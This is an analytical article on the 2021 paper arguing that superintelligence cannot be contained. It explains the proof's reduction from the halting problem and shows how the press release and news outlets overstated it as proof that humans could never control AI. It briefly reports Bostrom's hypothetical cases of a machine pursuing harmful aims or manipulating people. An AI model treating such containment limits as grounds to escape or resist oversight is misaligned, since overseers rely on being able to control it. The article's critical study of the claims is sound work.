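# Media reception of the 2021 paper arguing that superintelligence cannot be contained

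## What the paper proves and what it assumes

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds in practically every field. Writers on artificial intelligence have long asked whether people could keep such an agent from doing harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. A press release from Max Planck, the German research organisation, and many news outlets presented this theorem as proof that humans could not control a superintelligent machine. The theorem is narrower than that, as the paper states in several places.

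The twelve-page paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Its six authors are Manuel Alfonseca (Autonomous University of Madrid), Manuel Cebrian (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin), Antonio Fernández Anta (IMDEA Networks Institute, Madrid), Lorenzo Coviello (University of California San Diego), Andrés Abeliuk (University of Chile) and Iyad Rahwan (also at the Max Planck institute in Berlin). They take their question from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the control problem, which is how the creators of a superintelligence can make sure that it acts in their interests. He describes two classes of methods. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection is meant to give the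 machine aims that suit humans from the start, for instance by programming ethical rules into it.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume a best case, in which engineers have a perfect box and experts can test a superintelligence inside it at no risk. They ask whether the experts could then establish with certainty that the machine is safe to let out. In the paper, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. A box that nobody ever opens would prevent all harm but fail this definition, because it would also block harmless programs.

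### The proof

The argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can and cannot do. Its standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any algorithm. Some programs run forever, and the halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program is not enough to decide this, because a program that is still running may stop later, however long it has already run.

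No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. This result goes back to work by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church in 1936. Suppose a checker existed that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no algorithm always finishes with the right answer on every case. Many individual programs plainly stop or plainly do not, and Alfonseca and colleagues note in their glossary that the result does not rule out predicting what those programs will do.

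"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" divides containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE otherwise. The paper calls computing Harm for all R and D the harming problem. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the program if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE. Anyone who had Harm could write Control in a few lines, so containment depends on whether Harm can be computed.

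To show that Harm cannot exist, the authors construct another program, HaltHarm(T, I). It takes any Turing machine T with an input I and does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time.

Step 1 hurts nobody, because T works in isolation from the outside world. Step 2 begins only if step 1 ends. So HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans exactly when T stops on I. Now give HaltHarm to the supposed checker, with the pair (T, I) as its input:

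Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on I.

Anyone who had Harm could therefore use it to decide, for any T and I, whether T stops on input I. No algorithm can do that, so Harm cannot exist. This proves the paper's Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" states that a harm checker would have to simulate R in isolation, so that the check itself hurts nobody. The proof does not depend on this, because it rules out every harm-checking algorithm, including one that only reads R's code. It does not depend on any theory of harm either. If a routine that prints a full stop replaces HarmHumans(), the same steps prove that no algorithm can decide which programs print a full stop.

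Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test case. It states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Let T be a program that tries every combination of a, b, c and n in turn and stops at the first that satisfies the equation. A beginner could write it in a dozen lines. T stops if the theorem is false and runs forever if it is true. HaltHarm with this T inside therefore harms humans only if the theorem is false, and a harm checker would have to settle the theorem in order to answer. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his claim around 1637, but it remained unproven until Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Only since then has it been possible to certify those dozen lines as harmless. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic also published a complete computer-checked proof, which its model Claude had written in 11 days.

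An algorithm that always answers FALSE is therefore correct for this T. Theorem 1 shows that no single procedure is correct for every T, but it does not imply that any particular program's harmfulness must stay unknown.

### From all programs to a superintelligent machine

Theorem 1 is about programs in general, and Assumption 2 is added to apply it to superintelligence. The assumption is that the program R of a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can simulate every other Turing machine, and that R's input D, the state of the world, includes everything on which a universal machine can run. The proof also assumes that R's language contains at least one operation, HarmHumans(), that harms humans in finite time. For the purposes of the proof, a superintelligent machine is then at least as general as the whole collection of Turing machines. Corollary 3 follows,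 which states that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm makes the right decision, block or allow, in every case.

Universality is a weak assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Any laptop is one too, apart from its finite memory. The argument doesn't depend on great intelligence, so it applies equally to ordinary software.

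The corollary is less secure than the theorem if it is read as a claim about each superintelligent machine. A machine may be able to run any computation without being built to run a given one and then do harm. For example, a program could simulate whatever Turing machine it receives, discard the result, and contain no call to HarmHumans(), although its language offers that operation. This program satisfies Assumption 2 as written, but it is harmless on every input, so a checker for this program alone need only answer FALSE. The corollary holds for the whole class of machines that meet the assumption, and the authors explain it as meaning that no single algorithm can solve an arbitrary instance of the containment problem. Critics later objected that engineers deal with particular programs, never with the whole class.

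### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They base this on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory. In their wording, any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not, as would be the case with displaying superintelligence.

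That wording is too broad, because having exactly five states is a non-trivial property of Turing machines, and anyone can decide it by counting. Rice's theorem concerns only what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and programs that agree on every input always either all have it or all lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem covers whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, but not how long its code is.

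The restriction matters for intelligence, as Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would plausibly have thought it less intelligent, even if the replies were identical. Any program can be slowed down with idle loops without changing the function it computes. If intelligence requires a certain speed, the original program can be intelligent while the slowed version is not, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox concludes that intelligence has not been proved undecidable. He does not prove it decidable either, and he calls his premise about speed a conjecture.

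Fox similarly doubts that Rice's theorem applies to containment. He grants that never harming humans does fall under the theorem if the property concerns outputs alone. But he prefers a definition on which a contained machine must also leak nothing dangerous while it computes. A program that writes a secret on its tape and then erases it would fail, even if its output were harmless. Rice's theorem does not apply to containment defined this way. The objection does not affect Theorem 1, because its proof relies directly on the halting problem and does not use Rice's theorem.

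### Formal verification and busy beavers

Even without a checker for all programs, engineers might prove one program safe through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a particular program has a stated property. Alfonseca and colleagues think this method cannot be used for superintelligence. They write that existing techniques cover only highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and have been used in areas such as train scheduling. A superintelligent machine would run on a language that can express any algorithm, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They see no way to avoid this generality if such machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

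This is an engineering judgement that does not follow from Theorem 1. A general-purpose language does not by itself prevent proofs about particular programs, as the Fermat search shows. The open-ended input is a more serious obstacle, because a proof of harmlessness would need a mathematical description of the world and of what hurts people in it.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" uses busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty in practice. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and leaves behind the most symbols possible for its number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021 the paper described the five-state case as open. The record holder, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but researchers had still been unable to analyze about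 40 other machines. The paper calls it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than these tiny machines.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since proved, in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, that no five-state machine beats the 1989 record. They wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. Because no universal method exists, they devised several that each work for a large family of machines, and wrote individual proofs for 13 difficult machines. One of these 13 falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 10⁵¹ steps. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state values.

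People can therefore settle single cases of an undecidable problem. Alfonseca and colleagues had noted that a solution may exist for any fixed number of states, but that the complexity of the algorithm must grow without bound as the number rises. Among six-state machines, 608 remained undecided on 30 October 2026, according to *BB(6)*, a page maintained by bbchallenge, the online collaboration behind the five-state proof. Blanchard and colleagues point to a 748-state machine that stops only if ZF, a standard axiom system for mathematics, contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, nobody can prove from its axioms that this machine runs forever.

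### Total containment and practical safety

The abstract claims only that "total containment" is impossible in principle. After Corollary 3, the authors add that other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, also matter in practice, and that researchers have made progress on them by accepting approximate solutions. For containment, the best case would be "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. The July 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, lacks both the word "total" in its abstract and the passage on error rates.

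Read literally, the sentence on error rates is compatible with a checker that errs once in a trillion decisions. The paper supports the sentence by citing work on approximating the halting problem, but it does not show that a harm checker could reach such a rate or specify the population of programs over which to count errors.

In their closing discussion, Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that launching a smartphone app will not set off a chain reaction that transmits missile launch codes and starts a nuclear war. People still use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that this will not happen. The researchers are unsure whether a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, partly because machine learning lets computers adapt, which makes their eventual behaviour harder to foresee. They state that computability theory "cannot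 answer this question", but they conclude from it that there is a mathematical limit on using one AI to guarantee that another carries no catastrophic risk at all.

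## What the authors and their institutes told the public

Alfonseca and five colleagues first made their result public in July 2016, four and a half years before the journal version, in a preprint with the same theorem and proof. In its abstract, they mention the major proposals for containing a superintelligence, then argue that "such containment" is impossible in principle. They changed this to "total containment" in the 2021 abstract and made the same change in the heading above the proof. A reader of the first version could conclude that every proposal in Bostrom's book fails. The 2021 wording is closer to the theorem, which concerns only a method that is right about every program.

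The abstract's last sentence became stronger, however. According to both versions, strict containment requires simulating a program that includes everything a universal Turing machine can run. The preprint calls this "theoretically (and practically) infeasible", and in 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues changed "infeasible" to "impossible". Simulation is possible in theory, since a universal Turing machine does it, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether the simulation will ever reach a harmful step. "Infeasible" could at least mean that the simulation would take too long.

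The authors added caveats to the body of the paper in the meantime. Besides the passage on error rates, they added a glossary entry explaining that the halting problem does not make every program unpredictable, and a remark that the busy beaver problem may be solvable for any fixed number of states. The first reporters to cover the result did not have these passages.

The preprint also contained cartoons, most of which the authors later dropped. In the caption of the last one, someone explains that they cannot build an AI more powerful than "#4" and will have to take its word. This is misleading, because the theorem applies no matter how powerful the checker is.

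### The first article, in 2016

Jordan Pearson reported on the preprint for Motherboard, an online magazine of Vice Media, on 8 July 2016. He wrote that once an AI becomes superintelligent, "it will be impossible to contain it". The researchers' own word was "incomputable", which he thought "perhaps even more damning". The technical term is weaker, since it means only that no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Pearson also overstated the halting problem when he wrote that no algorithm can correctly predict whether another will stop, since many algorithms can do this for many programs.

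Pearson presented the proof as a paradox in which one would first have to simulate the AI to contain it, but the AI already simulates everything else. The proof shows that anyone who had a harm checker could use it to solve the halting problem, and this argument is not circular in the way Pearson described. Pearson's version resembles the last sentence of the abstract and may well be based on it.

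Alfonseca explained the method to Pearson by email. He wrote that researchers prove that one problem "can be reduced to another one" and can then apply what they know about the second problem to the first. This is backwards for a proof of impossibility. To prove a new problem unsolvable, researchers must reduce a problem already known to be unsolvable to the new one. Even an easy problem can be reduced to an unsolvable one. For example, a programmer can reduce the question of whether a number is even to the halting problem by writing a program that stops exactly when its input is even. The paper does the reduction in the correct direction, so the mistake is only in his explanation.

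Pearson also included a caveat missing from the 2021 press release. He wrote that another team had concluded in 2014 that no algorithm can correctly predict whether another algorithm will act morally. Michael Byrne, an editor at Motherboard, had suggested that tests could still establish good behaviour with some certainty. Pearson added that people might still be able to make an algorithm that behaves properly from the start, even if they cannot predict its behaviour.

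This distinction between checking and designing is sound. A universal checker has to handle any program, whereas a designer chooses which program to write. Some programming languages, for example, allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed in advance. Every program in such a language stops, so the halting problem does not arise. These languages cannot express every algorithm, but a designer using a general language can still choose a program whose behaviour is provable.

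Alfonseca doubted that this approach would work for containment. If superintelligent AI were possible, he told Pearson, it "would not be feasible to make sure that it won't ever cause harm". He presented this as his belief, and the theorem does not prove it for any particular machine. On 23 August 2016, IMDEA Networks (2016), the Madrid institute where Fernández Anta works, reprinted the whole article on its website, including the caveat.

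### Asimov's First Law

Alfonseca made a much stronger claim in a January 2020 blog post about the First Law of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented in the 1940s. Under this law, a robot must neither injure people nor, by failing to act, let them be hurt. Alfonseca distinguished easy computational problems from those that would take any computer longer than the age of the universe, such as playing perfect chess, and those that no computer, ordinary or quantum, can solve. He put the First Law in the last group. He wrote that he and his co-authors had shown it to be equivalent to the halting problem, and that it therefore "cannot be implemented in robots, not just now, but never".

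The preprint does not prove this. It does criticise Asimov's laws, but on the grounds that programmers may be unwilling or unable to build them in and that a machine might find a way past them. The theorem concerns a checker for all programs, while a manufacturer who wanted a robot to obey the First Law would have to deal only with that robot's software. The paper's harm function also does not cover the second half of the law, on harm through inaction.

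"Equivalent" is also too strong. The proof shows that a harm checker would solve the halting problem, but not that a solution to the halting problem would provide a harm checker, which would also need an exact definition of harm and a model of the world. Those two requirements may make it very hard to keep real robots from hurting people, but they have nothing to do with the halting problem.

### The Max Planck press release

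The journal version brought the result to a much larger public. On 11 January 2021 the German science news service idw sent journalists *Computer Scientists* (2021), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* has almost the same text.

The institute states twice that the researchers have shown that controlling a superintelligent AI is impossible, the second time calling it "fundamentally impossible". In the paper, Control is a function that never makes a mistake, but readers of a press release will understand the word in its ordinary sense. People control dogs, aircraft and nuclear power stations without a procedure that predicts every outcome. The theorem shows that the function cannot exist, which leaves open how much ordinary control people could have.

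According to the release, the team reached its result through "theoretical calculations". The authors wrote a proof by contradiction, about half a page long, and did not work out any number from data or estimates. The phrase makes the result seem less certain than it is, as if it depended on such inputs rather than following from definitions. Readers also can't tell from the phrase that the result covers ordinary software.

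The release then describes a hypothetical AI that is connected to the internet, replaces all existing programs and takes control of every online machine in the world. The proof doesn't assume any of this. The idea of replacing all programs may come from a misreading of the abstract, where a superintelligence "will contain a program that includes all the programs" that a universal machine can execute. That phrase describes what the machine can compute, which is much the same as what a laptop can compute and doesn't involve replacing other programs.

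The institute next describes two families of safety methods, limiting what the AI can do and giving it good aims, and writes that the researchers "show" that these and other ideas have their limits. Alfonseca and colleagues mostly report limits that Bostrom and others had already described. For example, a machine told to maximise happiness might destroy all life and run computer simulations of happy thoughts instead, and a machine that works for rewards might not trust humans to deliver them. These arguments rest on imagined cases, and the theorem adds nothing to them. Bostrom's list also includes running the AI on inferior hardware and training it to stay within certain constraints, and neither method depends on a checker that can judge every program.

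The release follows the paper most closely when it describes a containment algorithm that simulates the AI first and halts it if it proves harmful. It adds that nobody can build such an algorithm "in our current paradigm of computing", which suggests that a new kind of computer might solve the problem. But the paper relies on the Church-Turing thesis, a widely accepted assumption that a Turing machine can compute whatever any algorithm can. Quantum computers solve some problems faster, but they do not make more problems solvable, as Alfonseca had told his blog readers a year earlier. To get around the theorem, a machine would have to do something no algorithm can, and nobody knows how to build one.

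The description also leaves out half of the algorithm's task, which is to let harmless programs run. The institute writes that the algorithm would ensure that the AI cannot harm people "under any circumstances". An algorithm could do this simply by blocking every program.

Cebrian says that some existing machines already perform important tasks "without programmers fully understanding how they learned it", which raises the question of whether they could become uncontrollable. The paper's introduction and discussion mention this worry about machine learning, but the theorem does not depend on it and holds equally for short programs whose programmers understand every line. The institute put the remark next to the claim of impossibility, which made the proof look like a finding about the AI systems of 2021.

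Rahwan tried to explain the halting problem without naming it. He said that an algorithm that commands an AI not to destroy the world "could inadvertently halt its own operations", and that observers would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. The difficulty in the proof is nearly the opposite, because a checker that works by simulation may never halt. If the simulated program runs forever, so does the check, and an observer may be unable to tell whether a verdict is still to come. Rahwan's remark about observers comes close to this point, but a checker that has stopped is easy to recognise, since its programmer can make it display a verdict.

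His conclusion that the containment algorithm is "unusable" does not follow from the theorem. Engineers could keep the AI switched off during the check, set a deadline, and block every program that the checker had not cleared by then. With an accurate model of the world, such a checker would always finish and would never release a harmful program. It would also block some harmless programs, and its value would depend on how many. Simulation alone could not clear an AI meant to run for years, because it would not end before the deadline. The checker would instead have to prove from the code that the AI is harmless. How often it could do so for a very capable system is an open engineering question that computability theory does not settle.

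Near the end, the institute writes that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would produce harm to the world. This keeps an important part of the authors' explanation, that no single algorithm can solve "an arbitrary instance" of the problem. But it omits "an arbitrary instance", so a reader can take "an AI" to mean one particular machine, and the authors proved nothing about any particular machine.

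The release does not mention the halting problem, error rates, approximate solutions or formal verification. It also omits the comparison with smartphone apps, which people trust without proof, and the authors' admission that computability theory cannot show whether a superintelligence would be safe in practice. A journalist who read only the release would not have known that the paper discussed these points.

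Two days later IMDEA Networks, Fernández Anta's institute, published its own version, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its headline is milder, and the line below it, taken from the abstract, describes the study as a history of the fear of superintelligence and of proposals for containment. IMDEA also cut the questions about whether such an AI would cure cancer or destroy humanity. But it kept "fundamentally impossible" and both quotations, and it added "with the dangers that that would entail" to Max Planck's statement that control would not be possible. It omitted the same qualifications as Max Planck.

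### What the authors said in interviews

Alfonseca summed up the result more carefully in an email to a reporter at the AI news site Synced, writing that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". Synced published the quote under the headline "Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI? New Study Says 'No'".

His summary is much closer to the theorem than the press release is, and it is hard to reconcile with his "never" of the year before. However, "not all" suggests that particular machines are beyond anyone's control, and the theorem does not identify any. Every checker gives a wrong answer or no answer for some program, but a different checker may handle that program correctly.

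Alfonseca told Synced that full control would also be impossible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs or robots as intelligent as people in a wide variety of fields. He argued that such systems would be equivalent to human beings, and asked whether a human being can be controlled in all circumstances. The comparison weakens the alarming reading of the theorem, because societies have never had a procedure that predicts what each person will do, and they manage, imperfectly, with laws, locks and supervision. A separate and more serious question is whether similar measures would work against something far more intelligent than the people applying them.

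He also said that experts estimated AGI might be another century or more away, and that it might never come, in which case "our theorem will become just a theoretical exercise".

Charles Q. Choi interviewed Alfonseca for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The opening of his article also appears in Electronic Specifier's *Good news about superintelligent AI*. Alfonseca again traced the question of control back to Asimov's First Law. Choi wrote that control "may be theoretically impossible", which is more cautious than the press release, but also that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting such an AI when it is about to be created. The paper claims only that people "may not even know" when superintelligent machines have arrived, and it bases even that on an overly broad version of Rice's theorem. People routinely recognise abilities in particular systems by testing them.

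The press releases and these articles quote Alfonseca, Cebrian and Rahwan, but not Abeliuk. Both releases place him at the University of Southern California, while the paper gives the University of Chile. His career record from Chile's national research agency, ANID's *Andrés Jonathan Abeliuk Kimelman*, explains the difference, listing him as a research scientist in California from 2018 to 2021 and now as an assistant professor in Chile. In August 2021, he and Claudio Gutiérrez published a history of AI, *Historia y evoluación de la inteligencia artificial*, in the University of Chile's magazine *Bits de Ciencia*. It cites the containment paper beside a few ethical questions about superintelligent robots: what rights and duties they would have, who would be responsible for them, and which decisions in human affairs people would let them make.

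## How news outlets retold the result

Outlets began publishing the Max Planck press release on 11 January 2021, the day it came out. By 25 February, Cambridge researchers had noted in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the paper had received a lot of press attention. Some outlets reprinted the release under a new headline, others had a writer retell it, and a few journalists interviewed someone.

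### Reprints, rewrites and interviews

Neuroscience News ran the release the same day idw sent it to journalists. The site kept almost every sentence, but wrote in its summary that controlling a superintelligence would be "fundamentally impossible for humans". At the foot of the page it added the paper's abstract, which contains two qualifications missing from the release, "total containment" and "in principle". The site also labelled the paper "closed access", although anyone can read it for free, so readers who believed the label had little reason to look for the original.

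The website Future Timeline (2021) reprinted the release on 15 January, and several trade magazines used it too. The Australian magazine Technology Decisions published a lightly edited version as *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021). Another version, ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable*, gave a full reference to the paper. The American magazine Manufacturing Business Technology used the headline *Computer Scientists Wouldn't Be Able to Control Super-Intelligent Machines*, which seems to be missing a colon and the word "We" after "Scientists", so it reads as a claim about computer scientists only. In Germany, the engineering magazine MaschinenMarkt lists an article of 25 January headed "Eine Super-KI wäre nicht kontrollierbar" ("A super-AI would not be controllable").

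Staff writers at other outlets based their articles on the press release, the abstract or each other's coverage. The technology site TNW (The Next Web) published *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* on 12 January 2021. Dan Robitzki wrote a short article for Futurism about a week after the paper appeared. The Dutch innovation site IO+ retold the release in *Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable*, and David Nield wrote about the paper for the popular science site ScienceAlert.

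Synced and *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed Alfonseca. The consumer technology site Lifewire was unusual in asking outsiders. It quoted emails from five, but none of them discusses the theorem in the quoted passages. Michalis Vazirgiannis, a computer scientist at the École Polytechnique in France, predicts that AI agents will eventually claim independence. The consultant Emmanuel Maggiori thinks that current systems are less accurate than their publicity suggests. Michael Berthold, co-founder of the software company KNIME, would use AI only where the risk is manageable, for instance to adjust room temperature but not to run a nuclear power plant. His position is close to the practical safety that Alfonseca and colleagues discuss at the end of their paper, but Lifewire does not mention that discussion.

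| Outlet | Date | Headline | Halting problem | Outside expert | Paper's qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience News | 11 January 2021 | We Wouldn't Be Able to Control Super Intelligent Machines | No | No | Only in the added abstract |
| TNW | 12 January 2021 | Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn | No | No | One assumption, quoted from the abstract |
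| Technology Decisions | 13 January 2021 | Can we control super-intelligent AI? Scientists think not | No | No | No |
| Synced | 14 January 2021 | Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI? New Study Says 'No' | No | No | Control possible "in some cases" |
| Robitzki (Futurism) | Undated, a week after the paper | Scientists: It'd Be Impossible to Control Superintelligent AI | No | No | No |
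| Mind Matters, quoting ScienceAlert | January 2021 | Researchers: It Would Be Impossible To Control Super AI | No | Yes, on AI in general | No |
| ScienceAlert | First version January 2021 | Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI | Yes | No | Halting predictable for some programs |
| IO+ | Undated | 'Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable' | No | No | No |
| Lifewire | Undated | Why experts say we should control AI now | No | Yes, five | No |

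### From one algorithm to all human control

Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out any single algorithm that handles every case of the containment problem. The release kept the words "no single algorithm", but Technology Decisions dropped "single". It wrote that "no algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world, which suggests that no algorithm could do so even for one particular AI.

The theorem has this the other way round. Every checker fails on some program, but the program can differ from one checker to the next. No single program defeats them all, because for any one program and input, either an algorithm that always answers TRUE or one that always answers FALSE must be right, though people may have to study the program to learn which.

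Other outlets presented the result as a limit on people rather than on algorithms. Robitzki wrote that humanity "will never be able to control" such an AI, although the caption above his text read only "might be impossible". Analytics India Magazine, an Indian trade publication, ran the headline *AI AI Captain! New Study Shows Humans Can't Control Superintelligent Machines*. Its list of key points begins with the claim that humans "currently struggle" to control superintelligent machines, as if some already existed. If people can compute only what algorithms can, the theorem also implies that they cannot judge every program perfectly. But people can also cut the power or decide not to build the machine, and the theorem does not apply to either.

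TNW's headline is closer to the paper because it is about containment algorithms. TNW also wrote that the team "argue" their case, and it quoted the abstract's assumption about what program a superintelligence would contain. But the headline's "won't stop" is too strong, since a checker that fails on some programs may still work on the superintelligence's program.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also included the story in its database of AI incidents and hazards. The AI-generated summary in the entry, *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), attributes the warning to "multiple studies" and reports that "effective containment or control" may be impossible. The "may" is cautious, but replacing "total" with "effective" changes the result, since a method can be effective without being perfect. The OECD classified the story as a hazard,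 meaning that AI development could plausibly lead to harm, and listed death among the possible harms. The theorem is not evidence of that, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume from the start that the machine's language contains an operation that harms humans.

### From a proof to an experiment

The paper introduces its main result with the words "Assume, by contradiction", the usual opening of a mathematical proof. The press release described the work as "theoretical calculations", and most rewrites of it repeated the word "calculations". ScienceAlert later wrote that scientists had "crunched the numbers". The futurist Matthew Griffin went further on his blog, Fanatical Futurist, with the headline "Scientists ran an experiment to prove a super intelligent AI couldn't be controlled", although the article describes no experiment.

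In *Artificial intelligence (AI) on track to become too smart to be kept in check*, a post on the science blogging site STEMGeeks, one blogger took the word "calculations" literally. The blogger found the paper "predictably short on actual calculations" and attributed this to unknown quantities, but the proof needs no such quantities. The blogger had cited the paper but mistook its theorem for a forecast with missing data. The blogger then proposed a low-tech kill switch, which the theorem does not rule out.

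### From a limit on all computers to a lack of technology

Robitzki writes that there is no way to contain such an AI "without technology far more advanced than what we can build today". Lifewire makes almost the same claim, and IO+ attributes the problem to "the current state of computer science" and adds that further research is needed. All three claims probably come from the release, which ruled out a containment algorithm "in our current paradigm of computing".

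"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" attributes the impossibility of containment to "fundamental limits inherent to computing itself", which a faster computer does not remove. Robitzki instead explains it by saying that the containment algorithm would have to be at least as powerful as the AI, but the proof includes no such comparison.

This mistake wrongly suggests that the theorem's limit could be overcome, when no advance in ordinary computing will produce a perfect checker for all programs. It also makes the practical problem seem harder than it may be. Engineers may not need such an advance to show that one particular system is safe, and further research could help them a great deal.

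### Who did the research

Two of the six authors, Cebrian and Rahwan, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The release describes an international team "including scientists from" their centre at the institute. Robitzki called the whole team "Max Planck scientists" and described the Max Planck Society as a "storied European research institution". This wording gives the claim the authority of a famous organisation and leaves out the lead author in Madrid. Neuroscience News credited the paper to "Manuel Cebrian et al.", although Alfonseca is the first author.

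Fanatical Futurist wrongly placed the research team in the United States. DeVore's article *Why Super-Intelligent AI Will Run Out Of Our Control*, on the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot, attributed the study to the journal that published it. These errors do not affect the theorem, but they make it harder for readers to find the paper and check the claim.

### ScienceAlert's article

Nield's article for ScienceAlert is one of the few that mention the halting problem, and other sites copied large parts of it. In *Researchers* (2021), the religious-leaning technology site Mind Matters quoted the opening of Nield's article and mistook it for the paper's media release. The site doubted that superintelligence is possible but did not question whether the proof showed what Nield claimed.

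Nield asks whether people could control a superintelligence and answers "Almost definitely not". The theorem is certain, so "almost" doesn't apply to it. Whether people could control a particular machine is a separate question, and the theorem can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

His main argument, which is not the paper's, is that control requires a simulation that people can analyse, and that they cannot simulate something they do not understand. A computer simulates a program by carrying out its instructions one after another, so nobody has to understand the program. For example, an emulator can run an old video game even if the user has never seen its code. The difficulty is that a simulation may run forever, even if the program is simple.

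Nield may have put the argument together from two passages in the paper. In the abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues state that strict containment requires simulation. Elsewhere, in a sentence ScienceAlert quotes, they write that a superintelligence might pursue objectives "potentially incomprehensible to humans, let alone controllable". That sentence comes from their discussion of Bostrom's book and is not part of the proof.

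The article also attributes to the authors the view that people cannot set rules such as "cause no harm to humans" without understanding what an AI might come up with. In their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues assume almost the opposite, that people can write down "a perfectly reliable set of control strategies" in a precise programming language. They then show that checking for harm is still undecidable.

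Nield's account of Turing's result is correct and better than anything in the release. He explains that people can know whether some specific programs will halt, but that no method works for every possible program. If he had applied the same distinction to AI, he would have roughly stated the theorem.

Instead he writes that a superintelligent AI "could feasibly hold every possible computer program in its memory at once". There are infinitely many programs, so no finite memory can hold them all. There are 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, possible files of just 40 bytes, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The claim and the release's idea of an AI that replaces all existing programs may come from the same phrase in the abstract. A universal machine reads each program it runs as input, rather than storing them all.

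The memory claim replaces the paper's central step, the HaltHarm program, which connects halting with harm. Without HaltHarm, a reader cannot see why a fact about endless loops matters for safety.

Nield concludes that any program written to stop AI from harming people may or may not halt, that nobody can be "absolutely sure either way", and that the AI is therefore "not containable". He ignores the distinction he had just drawn between some programs and every program. Programmers can ensure that a safety program halts by giving it a time limit. It will then fail on some programs, but a given AI is not necessarily one of them.

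The article then quotes Rahwan as saying that "this makes the containment algorithm unusable." In the release, "this" meant that an observer could not tell whether the algorithm was still working. Nield cut that explanation, so Rahwan appears to endorse Nield's own conclusion.

ScienceAlert reports that the study also "rejects" the idea of cutting an AI off from the internet, but the paper treats this as a trade-off between security and usefulness. Complete isolation could make an AI useless, but Alfonseca and colleagues also mention the milder measure of letting it answer only yes or no, which would give it less chance to manipulate people. They credit earlier researchers with working out the trade-offs of different methods and opening a way forward. Accepting a less useful machine in return for more safety would be consistent with the paper.

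Nield ends by saying that people might not notice when a superintelligence arrives, "such is its incomprehensibility". The paper also makes this claim, but derives it from Rice's theorem, which has nothing to do with whether people can understand a machine.

### Copies and reissues

Outlets repeated the mistakes when they reused the text. DeVore's version no longer mentioned algorithms or halting. It reduced the whole argument to the point about comprehension, saying that people who can't "wrap our heads around" what robots think could not program them to be harmless.

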